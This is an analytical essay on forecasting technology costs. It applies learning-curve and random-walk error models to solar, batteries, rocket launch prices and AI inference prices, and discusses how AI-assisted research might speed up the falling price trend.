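In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. This is a stricter test than checking how well a curve fits data the forecaster has already seen. One of the six formulas fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

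Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative output, gave the best forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, came close behind because output usually grows at a steady rate too. If output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20 percent, cost falls by 20 percent every three years under either law. A formula based only on the current year's output did slightly worse at short range, so economies of scale probably explain a good part of the fall in cost.

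The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. Using both laws also gives little protection against large errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law predicts too high a cost, the other nearly always does too, and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. The shocks add up instead of fading away. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead, then

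average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks produce the τ term, and misjudging the trend produces the τ²/m term, which is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data. With shocks of about 10 percent a year and ten years of data, the typical error is a factor of 1.4 after five years and 2.4 after twenty.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested a formula for the size of forecast errors on 53 technologies. The paper made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five years of changes. The formula described the errors well, especially once it accounted for the tendency of similar shocks to follow one another. Technologies that improved faster also had less predictable trends. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 log points a year with typical shocks of 0.24, while DNA sequencing costs fell by 0.84 with shocks of 0.83.

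These results may overstate how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13 that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. Launch would have looked like one of those 13 for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Nagy and colleagues had few technologies whose yearly output had fallen much, so their test shows little about what happens to costs when demand fails to appear, as happened with the Shuttle.

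### Why experts have missed in both directions

The most direct comparison with experts comes from energy. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked expert forecasts for six technologies, made in various past years, against actual costs in 2019. They did the same for the forecasts that Wright's and Moore's laws would have given from the same dates. The laws' central forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the true cost much more often. But nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated how far costs would fall.

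Extrapolation therefore beat the experts partly because its errors, though in the same direction, were smaller. All six technologies also went through the same period of subsidies and rapid growth, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, made a similar point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

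The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80 percent in ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. Battery forecasts have been similarly cautious. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to roughly $100 per kilowatt-hour by 2050, a price batteries reached in 2024.

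The paper recommends learning curves instead, but its forecast shows how much they depend on future output. Battery costs have fallen 28 percent per doubling, while production has grown 60 percent a year. Extending both trends to 2050 would take the price from $100 to about 30 cents. The paper forecasts $27, which takes only four more doublings and therefore implies that growth will slow sharply.

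People promoting a technology tend to make the opposite error and predict costs that are too low. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of American nuclear power costs that were too low by about a factor of three for several decades, and supporters of the Shuttle also underestimated its costs. Most solar and battery forecasters, by contrast, were outsiders protecting their reputations for good judgment.

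Experts may do better when they are asked about a technology's design rather than its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much it varies between customers. The forecaster then looks up how quickly similar technologies have got cheaper. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. The method's developers already knew those costs, so this isn't as convincing as a forecast made in advance. But the method offers a starting point for a technology with no cost record of its own.

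### Which learning rate gives $273 per kilogram?

The record of launch costs is now long enough for the same analysis. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) used data on 4,405 launches by more than 330 rocket versions to show that the average cost of putting a kilogram into low Earth orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Their main estimate of the learning rate is 21.2 percent, meaning that the cost falls by that much with each doubling of cumulative payload. Their central projections are $1,569 per kilogram for 2030 and $273 for 2040, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*.

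At a decline of 21.2 percent per doubling of cumulative payload, getting from $3,868 to $273 takes about 11 doublings, or more than 2,000 times the payload launched so far. But in the central scenario, annual payload grows by 13.3 percent a year, from 4,900 tonnes in 2025 to 32,000 in 2040. If the cumulative total grows at about the same rate, it doubles only 2.7 times, far fewer than the 11 doublings needed.

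The explanation is in their methods section. They found a break in the trend in 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew, and used only the steeper slope since then for the projection. They don't state that slope in the main text, but it can be worked out from the results:

(273 ÷ 3,868)^(1/2.7) ≈ 0.375

Each doubling therefore leaves 37.5 percent of the previous cost, a learning rate of about 62 percent. The 2030 projection gives 63 percent. The choice of rate changes the answer for 2040 enormously, even with the same growth in payload:

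| Period used to estimate the learning rate | Fall per doubling | Projected cost in 2040, $ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1989 | 17% | 2,340 |
| 1960–2025 | 21.2% | 2,030 |
| 1989–2025 | 44% | 810 |
| Since 2010 | About 62% | 273 |

Using the recent slope is defensible, since the trend did change. But most of the improvement over the past three decades came from customers and companies switching to cheaper rockets. Within a family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6 percent per doubling, or 8 percent per doubling since the Cold War. SpaceX already carries about three-quarters of the world's payload by Terzi and Nicoli's measure, so moving the rest to Falcon 9 couldn't lower the average much. The projection for 2040 is therefore in effect a forecast that Starship or something like it will be much cheaper and replace Falcon 9. Terzi and Nicoli themselves say that future reductions depend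 heavily on Starship.

The definition of cumulative output matters as much as the learning rate. Google's researchers reached $200 per kilogram with a learning rate of only 20 percent because they counted just SpaceX's own payload, starting from 400 tonnes, and a total that small doubles easily. Terzi and Nicoli counted everything anyone had launched since 1960, so their total doubles slowly and they need a higher learning rate to describe a similar fall. *The structure of technological learning* found the same problem in forecasts for equipment that makes hydrogen, where reasonable choices about whose experience counts led to very different projections from the same learning rate.

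The $3,868 figure also makes launches look cheaper than they were, because it divides cost by what rockets could carry instead of what they did carry. Three-quarters of 4,900 tonnes is about 22 tonnes for each of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches in 2025, roughly what a Falcon 9 can lift if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster. SpaceX recovers nearly all its boosters, and it reported an actual average of 13.4 tonnes per launch. The figures also leave out development costs.

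Terzi and Nicoli tested their method by fitting it to data up to 2015 and forecasting the next ten years. The most accurate version assumed that payload would grow at its 30-year average rate, and its forecast stayed within the margin of error until 2023. They concluded that the method tends to underestimate how far costs will fall. But Falcon 9 had been flying for five years by 2015, so this doesn't test whether the method could have predicted its arrival.

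### Forecasting from 1972 and from 2009

A harder test is to extrapolate from just before each of the two big changes in the trend. By Terzi and Nicoli's figures, the average cost fell from $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s, or about 12 percent a year. Extending that trend in 1972 would have given a forecast of around $2,200 for 1990. Costs instead stayed near $20,000 until the early 1990s, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of nine.

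That forecast would also have seemed to confirm what the experts were saying. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), which collects older cost estimates, reports that most experts in the early 1970s expected launch costs of about $2,200 per kilogram (in 2018 dollars) within a few years. The 1960s trend came from the enormous budgets and rapid move to bigger rockets during the race to the Moon, and it ended when the race did.

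Extrapolating from 2009 would have produced an error in the opposite direction. The starting level is uncertain. *Guided Self Replicating Factory* puts the average at $18,500 until about 2010, or $23,000 in 2024 dollars, but it also gives $6,900 for one large American rocket in 2002 and $18,400 for another. Terzi and Nicoli give more weight to rockets that carried more, and found that costs had been falling since the early 1990s, so their figure for 2009 should be lower than $23,000. The table uses both $23,000 and $11,000 as starting levels.

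| Forecast for 2025 | From $23,000 | From $11,000 | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stay the same | $23,000 | $11,000 | 2.8 to 5.9 |
| 17% per doubling, payload grows 4% a year | $19,400 | $9,300 | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| Costs fall 2.9% a year | $14,400 | $6,900 | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| 21.2% per doubling, payload grows 13.3% a year | $11,600 | $5,500 | 1.4 to 3.0 |

Only the first two rows use rates that a forecaster could plausibly have chosen at the time. The 2.9 and 21.2 percent rates come from Terzi and Nicoli's full record, which includes the years of cheap Falcon launches, and the 13.3 percent rate is the growth in payload after 2010. Every forecast is too high, even those that use this later data.

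The extrapolation's 95 percent range would also have missed the actual cost. By the relationship Farmer and Lafond found between how fast a technology's cost falls and how much it fluctuates, a cost that falls 2.9 percent a year typically has yearly shocks of about 4 percent. With 30 years of data, their basic formula gives a 95 percent range of a factor of 1.5 in either direction for a forecast 16 years ahead. For a starting cost of $11,000, that range is about $4,500 to $10,500, and the actual cost was $3,868. Their correction for shocks that are correlated from year to year would widen the range somewhat.

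The most optimistic insiders did no better than the trend. In 2014 SpaceX was aiming for less than $1,000 per kilogram, which after inflation is about a third of the 2025 average. Extrapolating the trend, which SpaceX broke, gave a figure that was too high by a similar factor.

### A worked forecast for AI

A forecaster of AI costs also has to choose which period's trend to extrapolate. The largest training run of 2020 cost $4.6 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would bring that to $366 million by 2025, close to the $490 million cost of Grok 4's run and much closer than the superforecasters' prediction of $38 million. But the best-known trend in 2022 was OpenAI's from 2018, and extrapolating it gave a cost of $200 billion. Epoch AI measured the 2.4-fold rate only in 2024, when much of the growth had already happened.

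The natural trend to extend for the price of a fixed level of performance is the 13-fold yearly fall that Roodman and Bye measured. By their comparison, this is about four times faster than the fall in costs for DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than for lithium batteries. That rate can't last indefinitely, because ten years of it would make the price 138 billion times lower. Epoch AI had earlier found a 40-fold yearly fall for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions and warned that the fastest recent falls might not persist. That caution was reasonable, although the two estimates measure price differently.

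Suppose a certain exam score was first reached a year ago, in December 2025, and now costs $1 a question at the cheapest seller. (The dollar is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those points, this price should fall 9.4-fold in the coming year. If it then stays at 4.7-fold, the total fall by December 2028 is

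9.4 × 4.7 ≈ 44

which takes the price from $1 to 2.3 cents. Ignoring the slowdown and using 13-fold throughout would give 0.6 cents.

The error range depends on K, the size of the random yearly shocks to price, which nobody has measured for AI over many years. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating how fast a technology's price falls to how large its shocks are. Extended to a 13-fold yearly fall, one curve gives shocks of about 1 log point a year and the other about 2. This extrapolation goes far beyond their data, in which even DNA sequencing got only about 2.3 times cheaper each year. The lower value seems more reasonable, because Epoch AI's rates for different kinds of test range from 7- to 19-fold a year, which is less than a factor of three.

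Roodman and Bye have rough evidence that the trend goes back to November 2021, so m is 5. For an 80 percent range, the multiplier from the appropriate statistical distribution is 1.53. Two years ahead, the range in logs is

1.53 × 1 × √(2 + 4/5) ≈ 2.6

in each direction, which is a factor of 13. The forecast could therefore be a full year of average progress too early or too late.

| Date | Central forecast | 80 percent range | At a constant 13-fold a year |
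|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 11 cents | 2 to 57 cents | 7.7 cents |
| December 2028 | 2.3 cents | 0.2 to 29 cents | 0.6 cents |
| December 2029 | 0.5 cents | 0.02 to 14 cents | 0.05 cents |

These ranges are wide, but a buyer can still use them. A business that needs the price to fall by half within a year can be fairly confident that it will, while one that needs a 100-fold fall in two years is taking a big risk. With the higher value of K, the two-year range would be a factor of 169 in each direction, which would make the forecast nearly useless.

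One past case gives a rough check of this method. In January 2025, a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond was new and cost 30 cents a question. The method would have predicted a price of about 0.2 cents 18 months later. The actual price was 0.04 cents, about a fifth of the forecast but within the method's 80 percent range for that horizon. This test favors the method, because the 75-fold and 4.7-fold rates come from data that include this price drop. But Roodman and Bye chose the example to show how steeply prices can fall, so the price of a typical score would probably have been closer to the forecast.

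The table applies only to the lowest price for reaching a fixed score. The average price across the market has fallen much more slowly. Even if it fell 2.1-fold a year, as Zhu first estimated, $1 would become 23 cents after two years, ten times the central forecast for 2028.

### If chips or power run short

If chips stopped getting cheaper, the factor by which the price of a given level of performance falls each year would be divided by only 1.43. The central forecast for December 2028 would double, from 2.3 to 4.6 cents. If sellers also doubled their markups because customers were bidding for scarce capacity, the forecast would reach 9 cents, still well inside the range.

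There are signs of such a squeeze. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The two companies must be taking a larger share of that capacity, paying higher prices, or both. But supply can respond faster than in the launch industry. The total computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

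Solar prices also edged up in early 2021 because polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, had become very expensive, and Gambhir warned that prices could hit a floor. For AI, a long shortage of chips or electricity would probably do more damage by slowing research, because algorithms account for more of the price decline than hardware does, and researchers need chips to test new ones.

### If AI speeds up AI research

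The trend could also speed up. AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, so progress could feed on itself, which never happened with rockets. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

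METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

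The size of the change is much less certain than its direction. Other reasonable analyses of the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that this differs because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

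Better algorithms have made a given exam score about 3.2 times cheaper each year. If research moved twice as fast, they would make it about 10 times cheaper each year (3.2 × 3.2), and the total yearly fall in price would go from 13-fold to about 42-fold. In the worked example, the price in December 2028 would then be 0.2 cents instead of 2.3, at the bottom of the range. With the 1.4 figure for all developers, it would be about 0.9 cents.

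Even this may overstate the effect on prices. METR measured how quickly the best models were improving, and a developer can use faster research to build more capable models without making existing abilities cheaper. The 13-fold figure also includes some of the speed-up, since Roodman and Bye's data run into the second half of 2026. The acceleration might have to spread beyond Anthropic before it lowered prices much.

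Some readers of the assessment expect the acceleration to increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help, less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The mechanism is real, but the extrapolation rests on about one year of faster progress. Terzi and Nicoli had 15 years of data after 2010 when they identified the break in launch costs. Terzi still told Choi, in *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*, that "forecasting at moments of structural break is very hard in general".

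It may take a while to learn from prices which view is right. In the worked example, the price in December 2027 would be about 11 cents on the old trend and 3 cents if algorithms were improving twice as fast. Both are within the one-year range of 2 to 57 cents, so a forecaster couldn't tell which view was right by then from a single exam score, and would have to follow many scores at once or wait another year.
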